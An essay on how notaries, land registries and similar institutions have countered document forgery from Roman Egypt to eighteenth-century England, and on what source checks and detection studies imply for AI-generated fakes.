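# How Notaries, Registries, Title Insurance and Escrow Handle Forgery, and What Carries Over to AI Fabrication

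## What a document proves when forging it is cheap

Notaries, land registries, title insurers and escrow agents let strangers trade houses, land and other valuable things using papers that could have been forged. Some of their methods go back to Roman Egypt. For most of the time since, a good forgery took skill, equipment or patience. Generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound and video on request, now supplies much of that at very little cost. How well the old methods still work depends on which of them relied on forgery being hard.

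Forgery means making or altering a document, image or recording so that it seems to come from a source it did not come from. Because forgery concerns origin rather than truth, a forged deed may describe the right house and a genuine letter may contain lies. Authentication means establishing that an item is what its presenter says it is. Detection does this by examining the item itself, such as its ink, typeface or pixels, and judging whether it is fake. Institutional verification does it through a record, a witness, a procedure or a guarantor, without anyone judging whether the item looks genuine. A bank clerk who holds a driving licence up to the light is using detection. A clerk who asks the licensing office whether it issued that licence, and to whom, is making a source check, which is one form of institutional verification.

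A notary is an officer who certifies that an identified person signed or acknowledged a document. In civil-law countries the notary also drafts the document and keeps the original. A land registry is a public record of land ownership. Some registries only record deeds, which gives notice of claims without guaranteeing them, while others register title, so that the entry itself confers ownership. A title insurer defends the insured's ownership in court and pays for covered defects, including earlier forgeries, under a policy usually sold when someone buys or refinances a property. An escrow agent is a neutral party who holds money or documents until stated conditions are met. All of them do some detection, but the notary is probably the most exposed to forgery, since checking a stranger's identity card means judging whether a document looks right.

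### Trust and the base rate of forgery

How much a document proves depends partly on how many documents of its kind are fake. Edward Cheng, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, builds a model of authentication on this idea in *Deepfakes, Photographs, and Trust in Evidence* (2026). He uses it to argue that American courts need no new rules for deepfakes (convincing AI-made images and recordings), but the model applies to any kind of paper document. People start with a rough sense of how often evidence of a given kind is genuine. That base rate depends on how common forgery is, which depends partly on how difficult it is.

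Cheng's easy case is the banknote, which people accept almost without looking because counterfeits are rare. They are rare because notes carry security features and governments pursue counterfeiters. People trust spoken testimony much less to begin with, because anyone can lie. Which kinds of evidence deserve more trust also changes with technology. A handwritten note is now harder to fake than a computer printout, but when printing equipment was expensive, a printed letterhead was probably stronger evidence than a handwritten note. Cheap colour printing reversed that order. The number of forgeries need not rise in proportion as forging gets easier, because penalties and policing also affect it.

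Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns the model into arithmetic:

odds that an accepted item is fake = odds that it was fake before inspection × (share of forgeries that pass ÷ share of genuine items that pass)

These numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose 1 item in 1,000 is forged, and examiners pass 95% of genuine items and 20% of forgeries. Out of a million items, they accept 949,050 genuine ones and 200 fakes, so about 1 accepted item in 4,700 is fake. Now suppose cheap tools raise the share of forgeries to 1 item in 10, and 90% of forgeries pass. The same examiners accept 855,000 genuine items and 90,000 fakes, so about 9.5% of accepted items are fake. Changing only the share of items that are forged, or only the share of forgeries that pass, would show the effect of each.

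| Forged before inspection | Forgeries that pass | Accepted items that are fake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 20% | about 1 in 4,700 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | about 1 in 1,060 |
| 1 in 10 | 20% | about 1 in 44 |
| 1 in 10 | 90% | about 1 in 10.5 |

More fakes alone raise the risk more than a hundredfold, compared with about four and a half times for better fakes alone. The gap partly reflects the numbers chosen, but also arises because a pass rate that starts at 20% can grow at most fivefold, while a very low base rate can grow by a factor of hundreds.

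The true base rates of document forgery are mostly unknown. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of image generators and their misuse, cites a report by the identity-checking company Entrust that digital forgeries made up 57% of the document fraud it caught in the year to August 2024. That figure covers only the fakes one company detected, so it doesn't show what share of all the documents presented were fake, or how many fakes got through.

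### Asking the source

In the formula, the quality of a fake affects only one term, the share of forgeries that pass. A source check replaces that term with one that doesn't depend on the fake's quality. When a bank asks the passport office whether a passport is current and who holds it, the office never sees the forger's picture. The forgery then succeeds only if the office's record is wrong, if the forger can intercept the question or answer it, or if the bank's question doesn't cover the fact that matters.

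In the worse case above, 1 item in 10 is forged. If the source confirms 99% of genuine items and wrongly confirms 1 forgery in 1,000 (again, figures chosen for illustration), about 1 accepted item in 8,900 is fake. That is a smaller share than among the items the examiners accepted when forgeries were a hundred times rarer.

When a forger copies the details of someone else's real passport, a check against the records will correctly confirm that the passport exists. To catch stolen identities as well as invented ones, the check also has to tie the person presenting the document to the record.

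*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) argues that recognising synthetic media and preventing deception are separate abilities that need separate tests, and two attempted frauds support this. Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, recounts a case that Hong Kong police described in early 2024, in which an employee authorised large transfers after joining what looked like a confidential video meeting with senior colleagues. Fraudsters had assembled the meeting from public video and voice material. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026), a study of live face-swapping, puts the loss at 25 million US dollars. In the other case, described in the first paper, someone impersonated a Ferrari executive, and the recipient stopped the attack by asking a question that relied on knowledge the recipient and the real executive shared. The recipient did not need to judge the quality of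 the fake. Two cases can't show how often either outcome occurs, and companies handle many such incidents privately.

Ferrara argues more broadly that many institutions designed their procedures when certain proofs, such as a familiar voice or plausible paperwork, were hard to fake and therefore informative. How much less informative these proofs have become is an empirical question, and the answer differs by medium.

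### What generators can forge

Wu and colleagues reviewed the image generators available up to 1 October 2026. The developers advertise legible text in many languages, so these tools can produce notices, invoices and receipts as well as pictures. Users can correct one region at a time through conversation, so a forger can repair flaws until a document suits its target, and low prices make repeated attempts affordable. Google's Nano Banana Pro accepts up to fourteen reference images and keeps as many as five people consistent across pictures, so several fabricated photographs of one event can appear to corroborate each other. Some generators also search the web, and can place a real street sign in an incident that never happened. Most of this comes from the developers' own documentation, so it is evidence of what forgers could attempt, not how often they do. In April 2026, Chinese newspapers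 did examine some concrete cases, including a false announcement of an executive's appointment and a forged statement that a company had dissolved.

Identity documents are harder to fake well, because the real ones are physical objects with engraved portraits, microscopic text and holograms. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (Vinogradov, January 2026) tested open-source and publicly accessible image models on four tasks: generating a document from scratch, blending a clean template into a realistic background, swapping the portrait, and inserting text. The results looked plausible at a glance but failed close inspection. The models turned laser-engraved portraits into ordinary greyscale photographs, smoothed away background security patterns, garbled microtext and damaged parts of the document that were meant to stay unchanged. Vinogradov concluded that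 people may be overestimating the risk of forensically convincing fakes. However, only one specialist inspected the small set of examples, the study reports no error rates, and it tested the models without tuning them.

Vinogradov also points out that blur, compression and poor lighting hide the details that gave the fakes away, and this caveat matters more than the main finding. Many banks and cryptocurrency exchanges accept a photograph or scan of an identity document from new customers, and the website OnlyFake sold fakes for that purpose. Its operator pleaded guilty in New York in February 2026. *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2026) describes pictures of passports and driving licences, covering all fifty US states and about 56 other countries, which customers could order to look like a scan or a snapshot of a card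 lying on a table. The site generated at least 10,000 of them between 2021 and 2024. Vinogradov suspects that it mostly filled in templates with ordinary image editing and that AI played a small part. If so, cheap fake identity pictures were available before AI generators were good enough to make them, and microtext didn't matter because the buyer's bank was looking at a phone photo.

Das, C and Ramachandra (2026), in *From Forgeries to Foundation Models*, put the price of an OnlyFake document at roughly 15 dollars. They also found that AI tools often fail to write Chinese and Bengali correctly, a weakness that software could still exploit. In 200 attempts to insert text into identity documents, the tools reproduced valid characters in 98% of English fields, but only 12% of Chinese and 6% of Bengali fields. Newer generators are advertised as better at multilingual lettering, so this weakness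 may not last.

A single attacker can now fake a live video call. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* describes a set-up that uses one public photograph, face-swapping software running on a consumer graphics card, and a virtual camera that sends the result into the call. The study covered 108 live sessions, some genuine and some fake, with six people impersonating 24 identities using two such tools. The researchers asked participants to make random gestures, which can break the illusion when the software has to render an unusual pose or a covered face. Some gestures helped little or not at all.

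### How well people and software can tell

The best evidence on how well people spot fake still photographs comes from *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026). The study paired 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes (cracked screens, spoiled food, dented cars, receipts) with a counterpart from each of six generators, 1,200 fakes in all. Each of 136 untrained adults judged ten real and ten synthetic images. They were right 64.8% of the time, missing 34.6% of the fakes and rejecting 35.8% of the real pictures. Against the two strongest generators, they detected 48.5% and 51.0% of the fakes, about chance. Slower answers were less accurate, with 61% correct in the slowest fifth and 72% in the fastest.

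Four general-purpose AI models that accept images never called a real photograph fake, but they caught only 32% to 58% of the synthetic ones, and an average of 5.9% of those from the hardest generator. Three specialised detectors did worse, and the best of them caught 9.2% of the fakes. Combining the four general-purpose models would not solve this, because they tend to miss the same images. 38.8% of the fakes were missed by all four, compared with about 10% if their errors were independent. People and models make different mistakes, so using both helps, but both were wrong on 15.2% of the images.

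Tightening the threshold to stop forgeries can also block most genuine documents, as an identity-card test by Das and colleagues shows. They printed 140 synthetic cards on plastic, photographed each with four devices, mixed the results with 136 images of genuine documents, and ran nine publicly available models on them. At default settings, the models accepted between 24% and 37% of the forgeries. When set to accept only 1% of forgeries, every model rejected more than 70% of the genuine documents, and two rejected all of them, which would be unworkable for a bank. The general-purpose models in this test (GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5) were older than those Tan and colleagues used, and none of the models tested had seen these document templates, so a system tuned to one country's cards might do much better.

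How well people detect fake video depends heavily on how new the generator is. *Is this real?* (2026) summarises earlier studies that put people's accuracy on deepfake videos anywhere from 58% to 89%. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026) showed people 18 real clips and 18 recent AI-generated ones and found 60% accuracy. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) used a harder test, with 271 real videos of one person speaking to an audience, camera or interviewer and 2,420 synthetic ones from seven generators. An estimated 118 student volunteers, mostly from technical universities, watched five-second clips without sound. They correctly identified 76.0% of the real videos and 52.6% of the fakes.

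One generator in that study, LTX 2.3, made fakes from the first frame of a real video. Viewers called 74.8% of those fakes real, compared with 76.0% of the real videos. The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.98, so by Bayes' rule a human verdict of "real" barely changes the odds from the base rate.

Shykula and colleagues also tested nine detection programs, scoring each by how reliably it ranks a fake as more suspicious than a real video, where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance. One program that scored 94.3 on an older collection of face-swap videos scored 49.8 on the new clips, and the best of the nine scored 69.7. Outdated training data seems to explain much of the drop. When the researchers retrained the strongest program on clips from one recent generator, its scores rose above 93 on three commercial generators it had not been trained on. Training it on a different generator lowered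 its average score, though, so keeping a detector current depends partly on luck in which fakes appear next. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a similar result from outside the laboratory, a test on deepfakes that circulated on social media in 2024, in which no commercial detector reached 90% accuracy.

Cloned voices fool people most easily. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), participants heard pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was an AI clone of the speaker in the other, the median participant answered "same person" 83% of the time. For two different but similar voices the figure was 11%, so participants were not simply agreeing with everything. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (2025), listeners judged 72% of real voices and 70% of clones to be human. Written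 text is no more reliable as a sign of a human author. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which people took an AI model for a human 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation.

*Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. In its preregistered study (one that commits to its analysis in advance), participants did significantly better than chance on both faces and voices. That is still far less reliable than a payment or a house sale requires. Nearly all of these experiments also overstate how well people detect fakes in everyday life, because they ask participants to look for them. Wu and colleagues describe a test in which seventeen radiologists read a mixture of real X-rays and X-rays made by ChatGPT. Before anyone told them the purpose, 41% of them noticed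 the synthetic images. Once they knew, they sorted the images with 75% accuracy.

### The liar's dividend

Easy forgery also makes genuine evidence easier to deny. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the liar's dividend in 2019. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught by a real recording can call it fake and hope to be believed. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), which covers war-crimes trials, gives the example of a commander who responds to a video of an unlawful order by claiming that someone cloned the audio. The denial can help the commander even if it doesn't persuade the judges, presumably because the other side has to spend time and money rebutting it.

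*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines the dividend as one minus the probability a reasonable viewer should assign to the recording being genuine. In the first invented case, a recording that passed inspection has about a 0.02% chance of being fake, so a denial has almost no credibility. In the second, the chance is 9.5%, which might be enough for reasonable doubt. The dividend depends on the base rate the audience believes in. A viewer who thinks that half of all such recordings are fake, and that 90% of fakes would pass inspection, should give even a recording that has passed only a 51% chance of being real. Alarm about deepfakes can therefore help liars even where deepfakes are still rare.

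Some of the loss happens even when nobody lies. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, participants rejected 51.3% of the genuine receipts, and their reasons included creases, warped edges and uneven alignment, which are normal in thermal-printed paper. If 1 photograph in 1,000 were fake and viewers had the same overall error rates as those participants, about 547 of every 548 pictures they rejected would be genuine. People who did not expect fakes would reject fewer pictures, but they would also catch fewer fakes.

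Cheng expects base rates to adjust as the public learns about deepfakes, with trust moving from the recording to the person who vouches for it. That prediction seems right, though the adjustment makes real recordings less credible along with fake ones. Cheng worries more that different groups will settle on wildly different base rates and distrust each other's witnesses too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* looks to cryptographic signatures instead. If most authentic recordings carried one, as the C2PA standard for media files allows, liars would no longer gain by calling a signed recording fake, but they would gain more by calling an unsigned one fake.

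Checking a document with its source helps catch forgeries, and it also helps refute people who falsely call a genuine document fake. A seller who signed a deed gains little by calling the buyer's copy a fake if the registry holds a matching one. A passer-by's video of a shooting can't be checked this way, because no registry holds a copy.

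## Witnesses, matching copies and the first registers, AD 89 to 1265

Governments kept official records of private deals as early as the first century AD, though not always because of forgery. Over the next twelve centuries, officials in Egypt, Constantinople, England and Italy found ways to establish whether a deal had happened without relying on how the document looked. Each method had a different weak point, so a forger needed different help to get past each one.

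### Roman Egypt's property archive

In October AD 89 Marcus Mettius Rufus, the Roman prefect (governor) of Egypt, gave owners six months to register their property. Lenders had to register their mortgages, and others had to declare any claims they had on property. The order, translated in Attalus' *Edict of Mettius Rufus*, also required owners to say how they had acquired each property. A wife with a claim on her husband's property under local law had to note it on his return, and children had to do the same on their parents' returns if a public deed had settled the property on them. Rufus wanted to keep people who made agreements with these families from being "defrauded through ignorance".

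An owner can commit fraud using only genuine documents, by selling the same house twice or by borrowing against it without mentioning an earlier loan.

The returns went to a property record office, the *bibliothêkê enktêseôn*, in the district capital. Yiftach-Firanko, in *Comments on Andrea Jördens "Nochmals zur Bibliotheke Enkteseon"*, describes how a sale worked. The seller applied to the keepers of the archive, who looked up a sheet listing the seller's holdings and any claims on them. If they found no conflicting claim, they issued a written clearance, and only then could a public scribe draw up the deed. Afterwards the buyer reported the purchase, so that the next enquiry would find the right name. In the edict, Rufus declared deeds drawn up without clearance invalid and threatened the scribes with punishment. A second-century rule fined them 50 drachmas.

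The clearance was a source check, and it made a forged deed nearly useless on its own. Someone with a perfect forgery that gave them a neighbour's house would still have to get past the scribe, who needed the archive's permission. The archive's sheet would list the house under the neighbour's name, so the forger would have to pass for the neighbour, bribe a keeper, or plant a false return. Rufus expected false returns, so he ordered the archive to preserve older returns carefully, so that a later inquiry could convict people who had lied.

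The system depended on someone keeping the lists up to date, and for years nobody had done so properly. A district official, Claudius Arius, told Rufus that this was harming both private and public business. Earlier prefects had often ordered the lists revised. Rufus decided that this was impractical without starting again from fresh returns, and told the keepers to transfer each person's latest statement to new lists every five years. The government ordered everyone to register again on at least one other occasion. An outdated archive is worse than unhelpful, because a seller who has already sold a property will still appear to own it.

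Sellers could also avoid the archive, because a sale by private handwritten deed was lawful without registration. About 50 of the roughly 400 land sales that survive from the first three centuries AD take this form. Some scholars therefore doubt that the archive could ever have given a reliable picture, or that anyone meant it to. Yiftach-Firanko replies that private deeds were rare before about AD 150. Of the 199 sales from the earlier period in the database he uses, public scribes wrote 170 and only six were private deeds. In two or three of those six, the parties seem to have planned to replace the deed with a public one.

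Historians also disagree about why the Romans created the archive. Klaus Maresch connects it with taxation. In the first century the government began assigning public duties, such as collecting taxes, to private people, who had to make up any shortfall from their own property. Officials therefore needed to know who owned enough to cover one. Andrea Jördens accepts that the archive helped with this, but believes Rufus's statement that it was meant to protect buyers and lenders, and adds that clearer records meant fewer lawsuits for the governor to judge.

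Yiftach-Firanko agrees with Jördens and adds an explanation based on who wrote the deeds. Under Egypt's earlier Greek rulers, only certain state officials could write Greek land sales, so the state could keep track of them. After the Roman conquest, local writing offices began producing sales too, and the government made people register these in Alexandria, which was presumably expensive. A nearby archive, introduced in the early 50s and given its final form in 72, let the local offices keep writing sales and made conflicting claims easy to discover.

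Rufus's edict is good evidence of what the archive was for in 89, but weaker evidence of why it was founded more than thirty years earlier. A governor also has reasons to present a burdensome order as protection for the public. None of the three explanations depends on forged deeds.

### Justinian's witnesses

In Constantinople in June 538, the emperor Justinian issued Novel 73, one of the laws he made after his main code. It opens with a case from Armenia, which he had heard himself, about a written agreement to exchange property. In Scott's (1932) translation, *The Enactments of Justinian. The Novels. LXXIII*, a comparison of handwriting first led to the conclusion that the agreement was a forgery. Then the witnesses who had signed it appeared and acknowledged it, and the court accepted it as genuine.

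Justinian blamed the method of comparing handwriting. Handwriting changes with age and weakness, he wrote, and a different pen and ink can remove the resemblance entirely. Forgers also work to imitate handwriting, so a court that relied on comparison could reject genuine documents and accept forged ones. Justinian was not completely confident in the Armenian witnesses either, since they may have been lying. He called the case unusual and said that the court relied on their statements "to some extent".

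Under his new rules, proof depended mostly on witnesses rather than on the writing. Anyone making a deposit, a loan or another private contract in writing should have at least three trustworthy witnesses, who either signed the document or could testify that they had seen it written. Judges could still compare handwriting, but comparison alone was no longer enough. If it conflicted with sworn testimony, Justinian considered the testimony more trustworthy, although he left the decision to the judge. A document with fewer than three witnesses was not automatically invalid, and someone who had accepted a signed paper with no witnesses could still resort to an oath. If a party could not write, the rules called for five witnesses who knew that party, including whoever did the writing.

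After this law, a forger needed three respectable people willing to lie under oath, rather than just a good imitation of one person's handwriting. The obvious way around this was to name witnesses who were dead or far away. Justinian allowed handwriting comparison in such cases, but the party asking for it had to swear that they were acting without malice and had no other proof. For a notary's document whose makers had all died, the judge also had to compare the handwriting of the parties and the witnesses, so a forger had to imitate several people's handwriting.

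*Conjectures and Criticism in Book 1 of the Codex Justinianus* calls Scott's translation of Justinian's code "notoriously unreliable", so it would be unwise to rely on its exact wording. But Scott is not the only source for the main points of Novel 73. In *I Memoriali del Comune di Bologna*, edited by Giansante, the historian Giovanna Morelli also describes it as a law about written contracts and their witnesses, in which Justinian recommended public registration as protection against forgery.

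A notary could serve as a witness too, but only if he had attended the signing. An earlier law, Novel 44 of 537, arose from a case in which a woman who could not write denied agreeing to some clauses in a deed that bore her name. According to *The Enactments of Justinian. The Novels. XLIV* (Scott, 1932), the notary told the judge that he recognised the handwriting but had left the matter to a clerk. The clerk had attended the signing but had not written the text, and nobody could find the man who wrote it. Justinian ordered notaries to attend in person, and a notary who disobeyed would lose his post to the assistant he had sent. Each notary could name one official substitute. Deeds signed without the notary stayed valid, because Justinian did not want clients to suffer for his absence.

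Novel 44 also required notaries in Constantinople to write each deed on a sheet that still carried its official heading, the protocol, which gave a finance minister's title and the date. Forgers had been attaching headings taken from other documents. Under the rule, someone who wanted to backdate a deed needed blank official paper from the right period. Unlike the witness rules, this requirement helped detect forgery, and it worked only while old blank sheets were hard to get.

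The parties could avoid the formalities of proof if they both agreed to record the document in a public registry. Morelli, in Giansante's collection, explains that in late Roman registration someone read the document out and an official copied all of it into a register. A forger had to change the official's book as well as the document. Buyers could learn about existing claims from Egypt's archive, whereas Justinian seems to have valued registration mainly as proof that a document was authentic. He kept it as a requirement for large gifts but not for sales of land.

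Justinian did not want people to go to great expense over small things, so he exempted contracts worth up to one pound of gold from these requirements. He also left existing customs in place in the countryside, where few people could write and act as witnesses. Small contracts were therefore easier to forge, but a forger gained less from each one.

### Cut parchment and the king's copy

In medieval England, a scribe could write an agreement two or more times on one sheet of parchment, then cut the copies apart along a wavy or indented line. Each party kept a copy, and people could check the copies by putting them back together, since only genuine ones would fit. This made forgery harder for outsiders, who had never seen the edge they needed to match.

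The cut was less useful against forgery by one of the parties. Someone who held a genuine piece could trace its edge onto new parchment and write in better terms. The two pieces would then fit together but state different terms, and a judge would have to choose between them. A third copy, kept by someone with no interest in the deal, lets the judge check which piece is genuine.

From 1195 the king's court kept its own copy of land agreements made before it. The National Archives' *Land and property ownership* describes the usual layout, in which the buyer's and seller's copies were side by side and the court's copy ran across the bottom, or foot, of the sheet. These agreements were called final concords, or fines, so the court's copies became known as feet of fines. To forge an agreement successfully, a party also had to replace the foot, which from the thirteenth century was in the royal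 treasury. Medieval Writing's *Chirographs, Indentures and Final Concords* shows a set from 1272 in which all three pieces survive. Medieval Genealogy explains that the court also heard the agreement read aloud, that an official called the chirographer made a separate note of it, and that the parties received a date to collect their copies.

A deal could enter this system only through a lawsuit, so buyers and sellers invented one. The buyer sued the seller, and they "settled" by agreeing that the land should change hands. The University of Nottingham calls the procedure fake, and The National Archives says that most of the disputes were fictitious. People wanted the transfer in the king's records, which also protected it against forgery. The agreement itself was genuine, but by the fourteenth century the sum of money it stated was no longer the real price.

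A matching foot proved that the agreement had gone through the court, but not that the seller owned the land or that the person who appeared as the seller was who they claimed to be. The court also had to be able to find the foot, and The National Archives' *Court of Common Pleas, General Eyres and Court of King's Bench* mentions some on which the chirographer forgot to write the county. Later archivists had to put these in files for "unknown counties". Even so, people kept making fines until Parliament abolished them in 1833.

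### The notary's register

In Justinian's courts, a notary normally had to swear to a document in person. By the thirteenth century, an Italian notary's document counted as proof on its own. Rolandino, the leading teacher of notaries in Bologna, held that it deserved belief without any other support. This quality was called public faith (*fides publica*). Notaries had it because a public authority had appointed them, usually the emperor or the pope and later some cities.

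*Auscultauerint cum notario* (Darovec, 2015) traces how notaries took over from witnesses. A law of 832 made notaries in the Frankish empire swear not to write false documents. For a long time witnesses still had to sign a deed, or mark it with a cross if they could not write. Later the notary only had to list their names. This made deals easier, but a forger who could corrupt the notary no longer needed three other people to lie.

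Notaries also began keeping books. The earliest known mention of one comes from Genoa in 1156, when a notary called Giovanni copied a document out of his late teacher's notebook. Troadec (2015), in *Actum Rome*, describes the later Roman practice, in which a deal could pass through three versions:

- First, the notary took brief notes in front of the parties and witnesses, including the date, the names and the terms.
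- Soon afterwards he entered the deal in his register, in abbreviated form. This entry had full value as proof.
- If a client asked, he then wrote out a full version on parchment, signed it and drew his personal sign on it. He could do this years later, and more than once.

The notary's register entry settled disputes, although the client's parchment looked like the original. Under Rome's statutes of 1363, if one side produced a notary's document in court and the other swore that it was suspect, the judge had to make the notary bring the register entry. The statutes also required notaries to write down the witnesses' names and the substance of the deal before leaving the place where the parties had made it, so that the truth would not change through forgetfulness.

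A skilled penman could forge the parchment and copy the notary's sign, but if anyone asked for the register, the notary would find no entry. As in Egypt, the check relied on a record that the forger did not control. Unlike the Egyptian archive, this record belonged to one private professional, who often kept it in his own house. Civil-law notaries still keep the original today, so their clients similarly depend on the notary's honesty and safekeeping.

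Some notaries were careless. Troadec found fifteenth-century registers in Rome with blanks where the price of a house or the name of a party should have been. In thirteenth-century Bologna, the law professor Odofredo complained that notaries wrote up deals afterwards from memory, adding and leaving out whatever they thought fit. Other notaries forged documents. Darovec describes Michael of Parma, a notary and teacher of notaries whom a court convicted of forging documents in the Istrian town of Piran in 1330. The court sentenced him to lose his right hand, though nobody knows whether the town carried out the sentence. Bologna's statutes also punished forging public documents with the loss of a hand.

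Registers could also disappear when a notary died. Some towns let relatives who were also notaries keep them. Piran required the books to go to the town archive within three days. Bologna let its notaries do as they liked with their books. Many clients never paid for a parchment copy, so if the register was lost they had nothing to show a court.

### Bologna's Memoriali

In 1265, feuding between the Lambertazzi and Geremei factions had become so violent that Bologna gave emergency powers to two members of a religious order of knights, Loderingo degli Andalò and Catalano di Guido d'Ostia. Most of their decrees concerned crime and public order, but they also created an office to register private contracts in books called the Memoriali.

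The rules covered contracts, payment receipts, wills and other private acts worth more than 20 lire, roughly the price of a pair of working oxen or a fifth of a hectare of land. Acts with no definite stated value usually had to be registered too. The city paid a notary in each of its four quarters to act as registrar, and people reported their deals in person. They had until the next day, or three days for deals made on a Saturday or a holiday. The registrar recorded the date, place, witnesses, parties and subject of the deal, along with the notary who had drawn up the document.

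As Morelli explains in Giansante's collection, a contract not registered by the deadline was void, even between the people who had made it. The city also fined people who failed to register, or who tried to use an unregistered document in court. Notaries had to warn their clients about these penalties. Honest people must sometimes have lost a valid agreement because they were slow or badly advised, and jurists argued about the rule. Late in the century the judge Alberto da Gandino concluded that failure to register did make a document void.

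The short deadline made backdating difficult. Registrars entered deals day by day in order and usually crossed out the blank spaces, which made it hard to add one later. (Some scholars think this is why the books contain poems, including the earliest known copy of any of Dante's, from 1287.) If someone in 1268 invented a sale from 1266 and forged the notary's parchment perfectly, a court would check the 1266 book and find no entry. Bribing the original notary to add the sale to his own register would not help, because he didn't keep the city's book.

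At the end of each six-month term, the registrar had to make two copies of the city's book, which went to the Dominican and Franciscan friars. People could consult the copies only in the friars' presence, and in a dispute the friars' text prevailed. Once the copies were made, a forger needed access to the city archive and both convents to plant a false entry. The city later stopped requiring the copies.

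Wills had extra safeguards. The priest who had vouched for the identity of the person making the will also had to attend the registration. Sick men and all women registered through a representative, and for them the registrar sent a crier to the street where they lived to announce that they had made a will. This was an early second channel, since the news reached family and neighbours by a route the representative had not chosen.

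The registers stopped people from inventing deeds, but at first they did little to stop them from altering real ones. The entries were short summaries that left out important clauses, such as a wife's promise not to claim property that her husband was selling. Someone with a genuine deed could add such a clause, and the entry would still match. For wills, the registrar at first noted little more than that the will existed. Registrars began writing fuller entries in the 1280s, and from 1290 they had to name the heirs. Verona, Vicenza and Padua solved this problem in the early fifteenth century with offices that copied the whole text of each document.

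The office lasted until 1452, and 322 volumes survive, according to MemoBo's *The Bologna Memoriali*, the website of a project to digitise the books. They contain only a quarter to a third of the deeds that Bologna's notaries wrote, based on a comparison with a notary's own register. Deals under 20 lire and certain leases were exempt, and the comparison does not separate them from the deeds that people should have registered, so it cannot show how often people broke the law.

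Historians disagree about whether the city created the office because it distrusted notaries. Diana Tura, in Giansante's collection, thinks the purpose was partly to control notaries and partly to protect private rights. Bologna had about 600 working notaries, who were not easy to supervise. Morelli also mentions negligent and dishonest notaries among the causes of the forgeries that the law was meant to stop. Darovec, writing about this and similar offices along the Adriatic, argues that they did not come from distrust, because notaries staffed most of them. Yet he also describes them as a way to supervise notaries and prevent forged documents.

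The rules fit Tura's view better. The parties were responsible for registering a deal, and at first they reported it by word of mouth without having to bring any document, so the city's record did not depend on what their notary had written. The registrars were notaries too, so Bologna still relied on the profession, but no longer on the word of a single notary. The city fined registrars who did not accurately write down what the parties told them.

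Some notaries remained dishonest. In 1298 a judge in Bologna investigated a notary named Rodolfo, who was accused of recording a house or land sale as if the seller had been present, when the seller had taken no part in it. Registration could expose such a fraud if the real seller had to appear before the registrar. But if an accomplice posed as the seller, the registrar would record the false sale too.

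## Land registries and who bears the loss from a forged deed, from 1536

From the sixteenth century, England and its colonies built land registers. Impostors could get false entries into them, as they could in Bologna, and the courts had to decide what legal effect those entries had. When a forger sells someone else's house and disappears with the money, either the owner or the buyer ends up without the house, and somebody has to bear the loss. Who bears it depends mainly on whether the law treats the register as a file of documents or as the source of ownership.

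### Tax, perjury and secrecy

By the fifteenth century, English landholders commonly transferred land to friends, who held it for the landholder's benefit and later carried out the landholder's will. This arrangement, called a use, deprived the king and other lords of dues they would have collected when an heir inherited. Henry VIII wanted that revenue back, so the Statute of Uses of 1536 automatically gave legal ownership to whoever had the benefit of the land. *The Origins of the Statute of Uses* (2025) describes a side effect that the drafters seem to have noticed late. A buyer who had paid for land already had the benefit of it, so a private bargain would now transfer ownership immediately, leaving the buyer no time to make enquiries.

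Parliament fixed this in the same session with the Statute of Enrolments, officially the *Enrolment of Bargains of Lands, etc. Act 1535*. The title is dated 1535 because the English year then began in March. A sale of freehold land by private bargain now had no effect unless the parties put it in a sealed, indented document and enrolled it within six months, either at one of the king's courts in Westminster or before county officials.

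The Statute of Enrolments has no preamble, so Parliament gave no reason for it. Earlier drafts went much further. Under a bill that probably dates from 1529, someone would have read each deed of sale aloud in the parish before its registration in the county town. A later draft would have cancelled any use that the parties did not enter within forty days on a roll open to inspection. The historian Stanford Lehmberg thought the statute was aimed at secret conveyances, but *The Origins of the Statute of Uses* argues that this fits the draft better than the Act, which covered only ordinary sales. On that account, the statute was a patch to a tax law. It never became a general land register, because conveyancers avoided it by granting the buyer a short lease, which the statute did not cover, and then releasing the rest of the ownership by private deed.

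The Statute of Frauds of 1677, first headed *An Act for prevention of Frauds and Perjuryes*, was aimed at dishonest claims "upheld by Perjury and Subornation of Perjury". Under its land clauses, an interest in land that rested only on spoken words was no more than a tenancy at will, which either side could end at any time. A claimant could no longer win a farm by finding people to swear that its owner had promised it aloud. Parliament trusted signed paper over witnesses, the opposite of Justinian's approach. This made signed paper more worth forging, but the statute created no office to check it.

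Between 1704 and 1735 Parliament set up deeds registries in Middlesex and the three ridings of Yorkshire (encyclopaedia article *Registration of Deeds*, 1860). It set up the first, in the West Riding, on the grounds that local traders who owned land had trouble borrowing against it, because lenders could not see whether anyone else had a claim. In the Middlesex act of 1708, Parliament blamed the "secret Ways of conveying Lands". Dishonest owners were selling or mortgaging land they had already committed to someone else, ruining families who had saved for years to buy it. Under the act, a deed was void against a later buyer or lender who registered first, so buyers had a strong reason to register quickly.

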